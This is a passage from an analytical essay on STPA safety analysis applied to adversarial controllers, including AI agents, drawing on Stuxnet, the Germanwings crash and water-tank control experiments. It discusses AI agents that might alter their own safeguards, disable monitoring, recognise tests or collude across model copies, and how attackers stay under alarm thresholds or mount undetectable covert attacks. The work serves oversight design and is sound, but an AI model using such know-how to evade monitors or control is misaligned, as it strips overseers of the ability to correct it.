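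It also matters whether the agent's changes take effect before anyone has examined them. If someone outside the agent's influence must first approve any change to a safeguard, the drawing stays accurate in the meantime and the analyst can revise it. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, recommend audits and formal change-management procedures because control systems tend to decay as organisations grow complacent. Those procedures would also help against deliberate changes, if the agent doesn't prepare the audit.

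### A controller that is too slow

Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than he does. Just over two days pass at the company during an hour's meeting, and nearly 17 days pass while he sleeps for eight hours. In Jack Clark's account of the story (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the company develops "well-meaning ways" to route around the executive because it can't keep waiting for him. Clark, who was then on leave from the AI company Anthropic, found this "quite persuasive".

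Nobody in the story is hostile, so the argument applies to a loyal agent as well as to a treacherous one. STPA can state the difficulty as a comparison of times. A controller who reacts to events can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the process needs to cause the harm

Carlucci and colleagues describe a delayed human review, which cannot prevent harm that is complete before the review begins. Barrett and colleagues observe that a controller who is too slow to react has to predict instead, and that people would probably predict a complex, fast AI badly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a lack of "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. They include in that capacity both how often a system can intervene and how much force it can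 apply.

Yudkowsky had answered the problem of speed years before. When someone doubted that an advanced AI could improve very much overnight while nobody was watching, Yudkowsky replied that the designer should not have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself above a set amount until a programmer has checked the progress. It should also wait for an operator to approve a new capability, rather than depend on the operator to press a button in time. Whether the controller is faster than the process then no longer matters for safety, because the process cannot reach the dangerous state while the controller is still thinking. A drain valve that opens by itself unless someone holds it shut works on the same principle.

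Checking all of an agent's work limits its output. If an agent does in one hour work that takes a person 50 hours to check, a reviewer who works the same hours as the agent approves a fiftieth of what it produces, and the rest waits. A company would be under pressure to check less, which is Aguirre's third reason. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which the controllers know that they should take an AI offline but won't, because their revenue or a vital service depends on it. So the argument from speed shows that control may require large sacrifices, which people may refuse to make, but not that control is impossible.

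A lack of understanding is harder to fix by waiting. Requiring a manager to sign every plumbing drawing doesn't help if the manager can't read the drawings. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it difficult to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, setting aside whether it would want to obey. If he is right, the overseer could have every control action in the control structure, and time to use them, without knowing which to choose.

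Overseers in that position may still be able to protect particular things. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require direct control over the AI. The overflow pipe fits this definition because it keeps the switchgear dry even if nobody governs or understands the caretaker. But it protects only what somebody thought to protect, and only from a danger simple enough for a pipe to prevent.

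### Weaker parties that control stronger ones

The best evidence against the case is that less capable parties do control more capable ones. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive with thousands of employees. A board of directors is a more striking example, because it may meet only a few times a year yet can replace the chief executive and change the company's purpose.

Chin and colleagues describe control as existing at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A company's board doesn't control individual invoices and doesn't need to. It can act slowly because most of what happens between its meetings is reversible, or at least survivable. This suggests that an overseer can leave fast decisions to an AI agent if irreversible ones have to wait for the overseer.

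Boards also depend on feedback that the people they oversee choose to give. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who can get private advice from an AI, and so has less reason to share information with the directors in return for theirs. Firms in the model respond by making their boards less independent. This restores the flow of information, but the directors then monitor less intensely and the chief executive becomes harder to remove. That trade may be tolerable with an executive who shares some of the firm's interests, but it would be a bad one with an agent that wanted the monitoring to stop. In the model, a board that adopts AI itself avoids part of the damage.

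The comparison with organisations fails on several of the reasons why the weaker party stays in charge. An organisation is more capable than its chief executive only when its members cooperate, and thousands of people with separate interests find it hard to conspire without somebody revealing it. Many copies of one AI model might share the same aim. Employees also work at about the executive's speed. They can lose their salaries or go to prison, but nobody knows how to make a comparable threat to an AI, or whether it would care.

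Organisations also benefit from long practice. Double signatures, outside auditors and compulsory holidays for bank staff exist because earlier employees stole. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral takes it seriously when a system is so new that its builders must invent their own best practices. The comparison therefore gives a reason to borrow from organisations, and some hope for agents of roughly human ability that work separately. It gives much less hope for a superintelligence, and Barrett and colleagues themselves call controlling one a different challenge from controlling a human organisation.

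### When no control structure would work

Even if the pessimists are right that no arrangement of controllers could keep some future system within its limits, drawing a control structure for it could still be useful. Barrett and colleagues argue that the drawing could show the designers that the system is uncontrollable "and hence that it should not be built". This is slightly at odds with their statement that the framework doesn't address whether anyone should deploy more capable systems, but the point is sound, just as a load calculation is useful when it shows an engineer that a bridge cannot carry its load.

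STPA would not give that verdict as clearly as a calculation does. It gives the analyst a list of constraints, such as that oversight must act faster than the agent can do harm. If the team can't find a design that satisfies one of them, either no such design exists or the team hasn't thought of it, and in both cases the team has a reason not to go ahead with the designs it has. A finding that the system is controllable deserves less trust, because a drawing with an arrow labelled "stop" from the overseer to the agent can make a system look controllable when nobody has established that the stop command would work.

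Aguirre allows that control might be possible through formally verified systems, which come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour, if developers took extreme care and expanded capability gradually. He thinks this would need a near-complete reversal of current priorities. A company that found its planned system uncontrollable might still build it, for fear that a rival would do so first. Aguirre answers that the winner of such a race would not control the system for long, if at all, so winning is not worthwhile. That should persuade a company that believes its system is uncontrollable, but a company in a race has a strong incentive to doubt this.

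## Where the adversary sits: outside, on a channel or in an authorised role

Much of the disagreement between these positions comes from placing the adversary in different parts of the system, and an argument that is right about one adversary may be wrong about another. Leveson's adversary forges or blocks the signals to an aircraft's brakes, and the Southampton team's is a dishonest customer who tampers with a wire. Barrett and colleagues put a possibly deceptive AI at the bottom of the control diagram, while the pessimists imagine one that can change the control structure itself.

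An adversary can sit in only a few places in a control loop. The water tank can illustrate all but the last. These places specify the adversary's position in more detail than the SEMA grid, which separates only system from environment.

| Where the adversary sits | Part of the loop affected | What an STPA-Sec analyst would write down | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment: a stranger plugs the drain pipe outside the building | The process, through a disturbance | A worst-case condition, or a scenario in which a correct command has no effect | The analyst has imagined conditions as bad as an attacker can arrange |
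| On a channel: a laptop in the street sends false gauge readings | Feedback or commands on their way | A scenario in which false feedback misleads the controller, or a forged command reaches the valve | The controllers at each end are still trying to do their jobs |
| In a controller that an outsider has taken over: a stranger replaces the computer's program | The decision rule, and every report the controller passes up | A scenario in which somebody has altered the decision rule | The controller still does what the analyst made it responsible for |
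| In an authorised person: the caretaker wants the flood | The purpose behind the commands | An unsafe command, with a cause that the analyst has to think of unprompted | A controller with accurate information will act safely |
| In an authorised AI agent whose goals came from training | The purpose behind the commands, and the agent's reports about itself | An unsafe command from the agent, or an overseer's mistaken belief about it | Somebody knows, or can find out, what the controller is trying to do |

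The caretaker's row is awkward for the standard method. Leveson and Thomas list four reasons why a controller might act unsafely, and three clearly do not apply, because the caretaker is in good health, nobody ordered the flood, and he is right about the water level. The fourth is a flawed decision rule. An analyst could count his wish for a flood as such a flaw, but the usual remedy is to correct the rule, and he does not want it corrected.

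### Stuxnet: a deceived controller or a hijacked one

Young and Leveson's 2014 column follows the friendly-fire example with Stuxnet. In their account, the automated controller at the Iranian plant registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, and ordered them to speed up when they were already at full speed. This puts the attacker on a channel, because the controller is operating normally on a false reading, like the operator who fires at a friendly aircraft.

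The specialists who took Stuxnet's code apart give a different account. The Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in tall, fragile rotors, which can break if they turn too fast or if the gas pressure rises. Stuxnet contained one attack on the controllers that manage the rotors' speed and another on the controllers that manage the valves protecting them.

Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (revised February 2011) describes the speed attack step by step. For about 13 days the malicious code only recorded how the motors were running. It then halted the controller's original program and sent its own settings to the frequency converters, the power supplies that control each motor's speed. It raised their maximum to 1,410 hertz, above the normal range of 807 to 1,210, and set them to run at that maximum. About 27 days later it took the motors down to 2 hertz, almost a stop, and back up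 to 1,064. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) gives matching figures in revolutions per minute: the normal speed of 63,000 rose to 84,600 for fifteen minutes in one attack and fell to 120 in the next.

On both accounts, the code running in place of the plant's own program commanded exactly the speeds the attackers wanted, so no controller mistook the speed. Young and Leveson identify the unsafe control action correctly but get its cause wrong.

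The people watching the screens did see false information, but specialists disagree about how this happened. Symantec describes Stuxnet playing back normal frequencies it had recorded. Langner calls replay in the speed attack a common misconception. He says any monitoring software would have read the speeds from the controller's memory, which the halted program had stopped updating, so it would have kept showing the last normal values. The two accounts may partly describe different mechanisms, since Symantec's replay runs in software on a Windows computer and Langner is discussing the controller. In either case, the operators would have seen normal speeds, but they were not issuing the commands.

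The attack on the valves comes closer to the column's description. Symantec found its code unfinished in the version it first studied, and *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, later described an older version that closed valves at Natanz. In Langner's reconstruction, the malicious code shut the valves that let gas out of a group of centrifuges while more gas kept flowing in. Small pressure controllers should then have opened exhaust valves when the pressure passed a threshold. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the calibration of these controllers so that they treated every reading as normal. On this account, the controllers had a false process model and withheld a control action that the plant needed.

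The main controller in the same attack was hijacked instead. Malicious code on it recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, both to the operators' screens and to the plant's own program, which kept running but no longer had any effect on the valves. The attack therefore involved both deceived controllers and a hijacked one that deceived them.

### What each reading asks of the designer

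An analyst could start from either account of the speed attack and write the same entry in the third step, such as "orders a rotor speed above the safe limit". In the fourth step, the two accounts lead to different constraints.

| If the controller was deceived | If somebody had hijacked the controller |
|---|---|
| The controller must compare two independent speed sensors | Something the controller cannot change must limit the rotor speed |
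| The controller must refuse to speed up when the sensors disagree | Operators must be able to learn the speed by a path that avoids the controller |
| Nobody may alter readings between the sensors and the controller | Operators must be able to stop the rotors without the controller |
| | Engineers must check the controller's program from a separate, trusted computer |

The first two constraints on the left are instructions to the controller's own program, which Stuxnet had halted. The third protects a link that the speed attack did not need to interfere with. All three protect well against a faulty sensor, but an engineer could have met them all and still lost the centrifuges.

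The details of the attack support the constraints on the right. Stuxnet rewrote the frequency converters' maximum, so a limit that exists only as a setting gives no protection from a controller that can change it. Stuxnet also altered the software engineers used to inspect the controllers, so an engineer who looked at an infected program saw a clean copy. Symantec adds that if the halted program was the one used for emergency shutdown, the operators could not have shut the plant down safely even after noticing the trouble. Langner remarks that staff in the hall could have detected the speed changes by another path, since they would have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets.

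Leveson's mechanical speed limiter would have worked on either reading, but only against the excessive speed. The other half of the attack slowed the rotors and never exceeded the limit. This was dangerous because a rotor vibrates at certain speeds on the way down and up, and can break each time it passes through them. An analyst who applied the four types of unsafe control action to "slow the rotors" as well as "speed up the rotors" might have found this danger without imagining an attacker.

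A hijacked controller looks like a disloyal insider to the rest of the loop. In the Stuxnet attack, the frequency converters received their commands from the controller authorised to send them, so the right-hand constraints are a good starting list for insiders too. But the hijackers first had to get in, and defenders can guard against that entry. Symantec suggests that a contractor or an insider may have brought Stuxnet in, knowingly or not, perhaps on a removable drive. A caretaker hired by the owner, or an AI agent that a company installed on purpose, doesn't have to break in, so defenders have no such entry to guard against.

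### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 took off from Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French civil aviation investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Half an hour after take-off the captain told the co-pilot he was leaving the cockpit. Less than thirty seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting. About four minutes after the captain left, someone used the keypad outside the door to request entry. Calls on the interphone, knocking and then violent blows followed. The co-pilot did not respond to any of them or to calls from the ground. Ten minutes after he changed the setting, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

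The BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, had planned the act and carried it out deliberately. He knew where the aircraft was going. His instruments did not give him false readings, and the autopilot, which nobody had tampered with, followed his inputs.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants weighed the safety risks of a stronger cockpit door and judged them small compared with the risk of an intruder. International rules then required doors that resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry by unauthorised people. The BEA observes that these measures assumed a threat from outside the cockpit, and that nobody fully considered one from inside.

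The designers planned for a pilot who could not open the door. In an emergency, a crew member outside can enter a special code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. But a pilot who moves a switch to "lock" cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this. The code works well when a pilot has fainted, and the switch lets a pilot keep out a hijacker who has forced the code from a flight attendant. Neither helps against a pilot who is awake and wants the door shut. The rule about silent aircraft in the friendly-fire example had a similar weakness.

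### From the locked door to a constraint

An STPA analysis of the cockpit would include these entries, among many others.

| Control action | Who gives it | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Select a lower altitude | The pilot at the controls | The new altitude is below the terrain ahead |
| Take over the controls | The other pilot | Not given while the pilot at the controls is flying towards terrain |
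| Unlock the door | Whoever is in the cockpit | Not given when the person outside is the one who could save the aircraft |
| Unlock the door | Whoever is in the cockpit | Given when the person outside would endanger the aircraft |

The two entries for the door conflict, and the right choice depends on who means harm. A door that always opened for the captain would address the Germanwings case, but it could have let in the captain of a JetBlue flight in 2012, which the BEA lists among earlier events. He began to talk incoherently, left the cockpit, and then tried to key in his code to get back. Passengers held him down, and the first officer diverted safely to Texas. The BEA also considered fingerprint readers and keys that a pilot could take along when leaving, and judged that such changes would either weaken security or add cost for little benefit.

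Looking at how the entries depend on one another gives a better constraint. If a pilot selects a fatal altitude, the other pilot needs to take over, which a locked door prevents. One person can be allowed to control either the door or the aircraft as long as someone else can intervene. The constraint is therefore that nobody may be alone in the cockpit with command of both the door and the flight controls. It applies regardless of motive, so it protects the passengers whether the pilot has fainted, is confused, or wants to die.

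Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended something very similar. It advised airlines to assess the risk of pilots leaving the cockpit and to keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or to find an equivalent measure. When a pilot leaves, a flight attendant can take the empty place. The attendant cannot fly the aircraft but can open the door, and the BEA adds that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's train of thought.

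The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't help if the second person in the cockpit cannot overcome the pilot. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight deliberately flew the aircraft into the ground, and his co-pilot, sitting beside him, could not stop him. The rule also lets one more person into the cockpit, who could also mean harm. Some airlines responded with extra security checks and kept temporary staff out of the role. The rule was still a reasonable trade-off on the evidence of the time, since many airlines had used the procedure before the crash and neither EASA nor its American counterpart knew of an incident it had caused.

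In July 2015 an EASA-led task force recommended keeping the rule and evaluating it after a year. That November a German task force agreed that the rule increased safety, although pilot and flight attendant unions suggested that airlines could drop it. Many European airlines were following it by March 2016, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). But the BEA's recommendations that month did not include a compulsory second person or a new door. The investigators acknowledged the rule's possible benefits and asked for a careful assessment of its security risks. Of the door, they wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

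### The loop above the cockpit

The BEA looked for remedies one level up, in the system that decides who may fly, where the pilot is the controlled process. Medical examiners issue a certificate each year, and their feedback consists of that year's examination and whatever the pilot reports in between. The authorities believed the co-pilot was fit. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the doctor nor the co-pilot told the airline or the licensing authority. Barrett and colleagues would describe this as a mistaken belief held by the controller above, as they do with a deceptive AI.

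The description is accurate and leads to useful remedies. The BEA proposed closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness and clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. It also looked at why a pilot would hide an illness. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, had no insurance against losing his income, and would probably have lost his career if he had reported himself. Threatening a controlled person with a heavy loss gives him a reason to behave well but also to spoil the feedback. The BEA therefore recommended reducing the consequences of losing a licence.

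Better feedback is of limited use when the person it depends on is unwilling to give it. Specialists told the BEA that assessment methods can fail when a patient hides an illness or pretends to be well, and that nobody can predict the onset of a sudden psychosis. The co-pilot had flown on 35 days in the previous three months, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern. An AI's overseers face the same difficulty when it recognises their tests, although the co-pilot had ordinary human reasons.

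The BEA explains that the accepted level of risk from a pilot's incapacity, which the industry calls the "1% rule", also assumes that the other pilot will be there to take over. That assumption holds for a heart attack, but a pilot acting deliberately can wait until the other has left the cockpit. The BEA suggested a target a hundred times stricter for dangerous mental disorders, while admitting that it might be hard to reach.

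The aircraft transmitted its selected altitude by radar, but French air traffic controllers did not get this feedback because their screens did not yet show it. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had already selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit, which the BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. If the screens had shown this, someone might have asked about it. The display would have helped less on the second flight, because controllers could act on it only by calling the aircraft, and their eleven calls went unanswered.

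### An agent in an authorised role

The constraint from the cockpit carries over fairly easily to AI agents. An agent should not have both the power to do harm and the power to shut out whoever would correct it. For the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues analyse, this would mean that an agent able to deploy code could not also change its own permissions, the monitoring, or the command that stops it. An analyst can check this from a list of permissions without knowing anything about the agent's goals. Whether agents would use such powers has to be judged from actual incidents.

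The two-person rule carries over less well to AI models. It relies on the second person having independent goals, and a flight attendant almost certainly does not share a pilot's wish to crash. When a company has one copy of a model watch another, both controllers come from the same training and may share any bad goal it produced. A person or a different model would be a safer second controller, although different models may also have learned from similar data.

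Deliberate acts by crew members are also rare. The BEA's search back to 1980 found 12 accidents or incidents in which a crew member had acted deliberately, might have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected the flight. Most involved no deaths or could not have involved a locked door. Passengers can reasonably trust a pilot they know nothing about, because pilots are separate people and very few want to crash. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a company that runs thousands of copies of one model, because the copies could all be trustworthy or all share the same fault. A long safe record from copies doing routine work is also weaker evidence of what the others would do in an unusual situation.

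The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the agent as a controlled process, as Barrett and colleagues do, or as a controller, as Carlucci and colleagues do. The cockpit case needed both. The medical loop, in which the co-pilot is the controlled process, explains why the authorities let him fly, but the constraint about the door comes only from analysing his commands as a controller.

### Insiders in the published studies

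Few STAMP studies treat a human insider as a controller who wants the loss. In *Beyond a series of security nets*, Williams (2015) applied STAMP and STPA to seaports, where he thought the usual approach relied too much on separate barriers, each with its own reliability. He wanted the analysis to reduce vulnerabilities caused by that reliance, by poor coordination among the organisations responsible for security, and by economic pressure. These are weaknesses among the people meant to protect the port, and none involves someone who wants to harm it.

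The threats come from another list, which Williams had given at a workshop that March: smuggled weapons of mass destruction, liquefied gas carriers turned into weapons, and cyber attacks. Insiders could help with any of these, but the division is still the familiar one between controllers who make mistakes and adversaries who attack. A customs officer who takes a bribe to clear a container belongs on both sides. Clearing a container that holds a weapon is an ordinary unsafe control action, which the analyst would find in the third step and could then explain by a forged manifest, a tired officer or a bribe.

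The Southampton team and Barrett and colleagues also leave out the disloyal human insider. AI researchers, including Mylius as well as Carlucci and colleagues, have been more willing to treat the controller as a possible adversary when it is an AI agent. This is probably partly because an AI, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings about the analysis, while an employer may find it hard to show staff a diagram of how each of them could seriously harm the company.

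Leveson's method lets an analyst model a disloyal insider by giving "because he wants the loss" as the cause of an unsafe control action. In practice, analysts have mostly assumed that a controller who acts unsafely is mistaken, broken or under someone else's influence. The method's four reasons for unsafe control actions encourage this assumption, because none of them easily fits a controller who fully understands the situation and chooses the harm.

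STPA examines control actions one at a time, which adds to the difficulty. Locking a cockpit door is unsafe only in certain contexts, such as when the person locking it has just ordered a fatal descent. The method allows any true state of the system as a context, so an analyst could record this one, but only after supposing that the same person gives both commands for the same reason. An analyst who assumes honest controllers has little reason to try such combinations, because one person is unlikely to make both mistakes independently. To cover insiders, the analyst would have to go back over the finished list of unsafe control actions and ask which of a controller's commands could block the correction of another of that controller's commands.

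## Whether a planning adversary differs from a worst-case disturbance

The rule that nobody may be alone in the cockpit with both the door and the flight controls applies regardless of the pilot's intent. Control engineers have proved a more general result that shows when a designer can ignore intent. The proof supports Young and Leveson's claim, that the source of a disruption does not matter, better than their own examples do. The result depends on conditions, and a planning attacker is more dangerous than a worst-case disturbance only where one of them fails.

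### Why planning can add nothing

Suppose a designer defines the set D of all values a disturbance could take at any one moment, then proves that the controller keeps the system safe for every sequence of values from D. The controller then also keeps the system safe against any opponent whose moves lie in D, even one that watches the system and chooses each move in response.

Suppose such an opponent could cause a loss by choosing a sequence of values from D. If the weather happened to produce the same sequence, the controller would respond in the same way and the same loss would follow. But the designer has already proved that no sequence from D leads to a loss, so no such opponent exists. The ability to plan makes no difference here because there is no harmful sequence for an opponent to find.

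Engineers use the same equivalence to calculate which states are safe. They have treated disturbances such as weather as adversaries for some time, because it makes the mathematics easier. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between two players. One player controls the system and steers it away from unsafe states. The other chooses the disturbance to push the system towards them, and sees the controller's choice at every instant. A real gust of wind does not react to an autopilot, but the paper explains that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does, so a player who always picks that one stands in for all of them. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) gives the disturbance the same advantage and calls the resulting notion of safety conservative.

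STPA's worst-case assumption has the same form, but STPA does not require the analyst to write D down or to prove anything about it.

### The tank in numbers

Suppose the water level in the tank must stay between 0, which is empty, and 10, which is the rim. Running dry now counts as a loss too, perhaps because the building's sprinklers use the tank. At each step, rain or use changes the level by anything from −1 to 1. The controller's valve can now add water as well as drain it, so that

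new level = old level + valve + disturbance

The controller aims for a level of 5. At each step the valve adds 5 minus the gauge reading, so it drains water when the reading is above 5. It can add or drain at most 2 per step. With an accurate gauge and a starting level of 5, the level always stays between 4 and 6.

Now suppose the gauge can be wrong by up to 4 in either direction. The worst error for an overflow is a reading 4 too low. If the level is 7 or less, the valve adds at most 2 and the rain at most 1, so the new level is at most 10. If the level is above 7, the reading is at least the level minus 4, so the valve adds at most 9 minus the level. The rain adds at most 1 more, so the new level is again at most 10. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the tank never runs dry.

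This calculation does not depend on where the errors come from. Errors from a worn gauge, electrical noise or a stranger who picks the worst error at every step are all harmless if none exceeds 4. Other cases are harmful, as the table shows.

| What happens | Disturbance at each step | Level at each step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes the gauge read 4 too low | +1 | 5, 8, 10, 10, 10 | Stays at the rim |
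| The gauge sticks at 5 | +1 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | Overflows on the sixth step |
| A hostile controller adds 2 | +1 | 5, 8, 11 | Overflows on the second step |
| A hostile controller adds 2, with a relief valve | +1 | 5, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Stays below the rim |
| A hostile controller drains 2, with a relief valve | −1 | 5, 2, −1 | Runs dry on the second step |

A stuck gauge is an ordinary fault, but it defeats a controller that can withstand an attacker who deliberately falsifies readings. The designer allowed for errors of up to 4, and the attacker stays within that limit. A gauge stuck at 5 exceeds it once the water level passes 9. This controller's ability to cope with a false reading therefore depends on the size of the error, whether or not the error is deliberate.

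The proof does not cover a hostile controller, because it relied on the valve to act correctly. The designer can still use the result by treating the controller's commands as part of the disturbance. A hostile controller can change the level by anything from −2 to 2, and the rain and use by anything from −1 to 1, so the new set D runs from −3 to 3. Something else must now control the level, so suppose the designer adds a relief valve that drains 3 per step whenever a separate float finds the level above 7. From 7 or below, the level can rise to 10 at most. Above 7, the relief valve cancels the largest possible rise. The water therefore never passes the rim, whatever the controller does and for whatever reason.

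This answers part of the earlier doubt about insiders. To protect the switchgear, the designer needed a complete account of what the controller could do to the water, but no profile of the controller or knowledge of its goals. That is still a demanding requirement. The relief valve works only if the controller cannot disable it, since otherwise the controller also chooses how the valve behaves. If an agent can alter the structure around it, even listing what it could do is hard.

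The relief valve also protects against only one of the two losses, because the hostile controller can still empty the tank. A designer focused on the switchgear might not notice this. A second float that adds 3 per step whenever the level falls below 3 fixes the problem.

Some disturbances are too large for any controller to handle. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas's definition of a robust control invariant set, which is a set of states that some control law can keep the system in forever, from any starting point in the set and for every permitted disturbance. The paper derives formulas for disturbances so large that no such set fits within the safe limits. In the tank example, an honest controller with an accurate gauge can cope with disturbances of up to 2, the most its valve can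 drain. If the disturbance can reach 2.5, the level can rise by 0.5 per step even with the valve fully open, and a tank that starts at 5 can overflow on the eleventh step. Trodden and colleagues point out that detecting the attack does not help the operator in such cases.

They also cite research in which very small but carefully chosen disturbances forced a control scheme past its limits. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) makes a similar point about robots and other AI systems that act on the physical world. It concludes that control-theoretic guarantees are fragile, because control theory assumes bounded disturbances and attackers can use a system's own dynamics to turn small errors into catastrophic failures. This is a little overstated, since the guarantees still hold for the disturbances they cover. But a controller with a long record of handling ordinary disturbances may have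 no guarantee against chosen ones of the same size, because nobody has checked every sequence.

### Why the odds do not carry over

The result covers what can happen, but not how likely it is. Suppose the relief valve and a floor drain in the attic each protect the switchgear, and each is out of order one day in 100. If they fail independently, both are out of order one day in 10,000, and the chance of at least one such day in a year is about 4%.

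Suppose the caretaker wants a flood and can block the floor drain. He can wait for a day when the relief valve is out of order, and the chance of at least one such day in a year is about 97%. If he can also disable the relief valve, he doesn't have to wait. Multiplying the two failure probabilities was correct for accidents because the failures were independent, but they are no longer independent when a person checks one barrier before attacking the other. The Germanwings co-pilot similarly waited until the captain had left the cockpit.

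*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computing. A computer keeps one of two pages of data in fast memory, and in each round somebody requests a page. If the requested page is not in fast memory, the computer has to fetch it, which counts as a miss, and then chooses at random which page to keep. If the requester fixes all the requests in advance, the chance that all n requests miss is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten requests. A requester who can see which page the computer kept can force a miss every time by asking for the other one.

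The earlier result doesn't apply when the controller makes random choices, even though the two requesters have the same moves available. The proof replays a recorded sequence and depends on the controller responding as before. A controller that makes random choices can respond differently the second time, so a sequence that did great harm in the first run may do little in the replay.

Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch*, use a replay to measure how much an opponent gains by watching. The method they study receives locations one at a time and decides at random whether to open a new facility, such as a depot, at each. The opponent sees which facilities are open and chooses the next location. The paper compares the expected cost of this run with that of a fresh run on the same locations. It proves that the opponent can increase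 the cost, but only by a factor that grows slowly with the ratio between the longest and shortest distances and doesn't depend on the number of locations. So a probabilistic guarantee can still hold in a weaker form against an opponent who reacts, if someone proves how much weaker. The paper notes that deterministic methods need no extra proof, because a guarantee for every fixed input already covers inputs that an opponent chooses along the way.

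Random inspections depend on the same secrecy as the random page. Suppose the building manager tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to check the attic. A caretaker who decided beforehand to tamper on ten particular days would have about one chance in a thousand of escaping inspection on all of them. If he can wait to see whether the manager's car arrives, he can tamper only on days without an inspection and escape every time. Keeping the coin toss secret can be hard. Chen and colleagues show that even an opponent with a fixed plan can benefit if the random result changes how many of its moves the program uses up, because its later moves then depend on the result even though it never saw it.

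This is a serious objection to fault trees and to any safety argument that multiplies the failure rates of separate barriers. It is a weaker objection to STPA, which does not use likelihoods, but accident rates are still a poor guide to which deliberate scenarios a company should address first.

Security researchers in control engineering use a substitute, described in the review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They count the fewest components an attacker would have to compromise, because they reason that attacks needing fewer resources are more likely. Adding the relief valve raises the count for a stranger who wants to flood the room from one component, the controller, to two. The caretaker already commands the controller, so even with the valve he needs to compromise only one more. For insiders, the count should therefore start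 from what each person's role already gives them.

### Four tanks and an alarm

The controller in the numerical example has no alarm, but most industrial systems have one, and a planner can try not to set it off. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) tested this on real water tanks. They define an attacker's resources as what the attacker knows about the system, what data the attacker can read, and what the attacker can change. The attacker also has a goal, which in their experiments is to make a tank overflow or run empty without triggering the alarm.

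Their rig had four tanks, controlled over a wireless network by a remote computer. An alarm program on the same computer compared the sensor readings with a mathematical model's predictions and went off if the difference was too large. They staged four attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker did | Effect on the tanks | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Blocked each sensor message at random, with a 90% chance | No significant change | None |
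| Replay | Replayed old readings from one sensor while draining water through a tap | One tank emptied | None |
| Growing false commands | Corrupted both pumps' commands so that the effects cancelled out at the sensors | One tank ran empty after about 25 seconds | Only after the tank was empty |
| Slow offset | Added a gradually increasing error to one pump's commands and one sensor's readings | One tank overflowed after about 155 seconds | None |

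The slow offset is the best example of planning. Teixeira and colleagues calculated the constant error that would move the water levels furthest without triggering the alarm. They introduced it gradually, adding a twentieth of the remaining difference at each step, because a sudden change would have been easier to detect. After the overflow, the attacker removed the error and the tanks went back to normal. An ordinary fault could have the same size and direction, but that would be very unlikely.

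The experiments in the table differ in more than whether the trouble was planned, so they don't show that random trouble is harmless and planned trouble is not. During the blocking attack, the tanks were operating at a constant level and the controller used the last reading it had received, so old readings were still nearly right. The planning attackers also had more access, and two of their attacks relied on detailed knowledge of the system. A fairer test would give a random attacker and a planning one the same access.

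The experiments show that an alarm is a different kind of defence from a relief valve. An alarm helps only if somebody notices and responds, so an attacker can defeat it by staying just below its threshold. A float and a relief valve on the fourth tank would have prevented the overflow even if nobody knew about the attack. The same difference applies to the tank in the attic. An alarm there that compared changes in the reading with the valve's commands would not detect the stuck gauge, because a valve that adds nothing and a reading that does not change are also normal in dry weather.

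In the most extreme case, the attacker knows the system completely and can change both the commands and the readings. According to Anand and colleagues, such an attacker can carry out a "covert" attack, which provably no alarm of this kind can detect. In the attic, the attacker would add 1 to the valve's flow at each step and subtract the accumulated extra water from each reading. The controller would receive the same readings as it would without the attack, while the real level rose over the rim in about six steps. Much of the research assumes that the attacker cannot alter commands and readings at the same time. Anand and colleagues adopt this assumption for most of their review but admit that it may not hold in practice.

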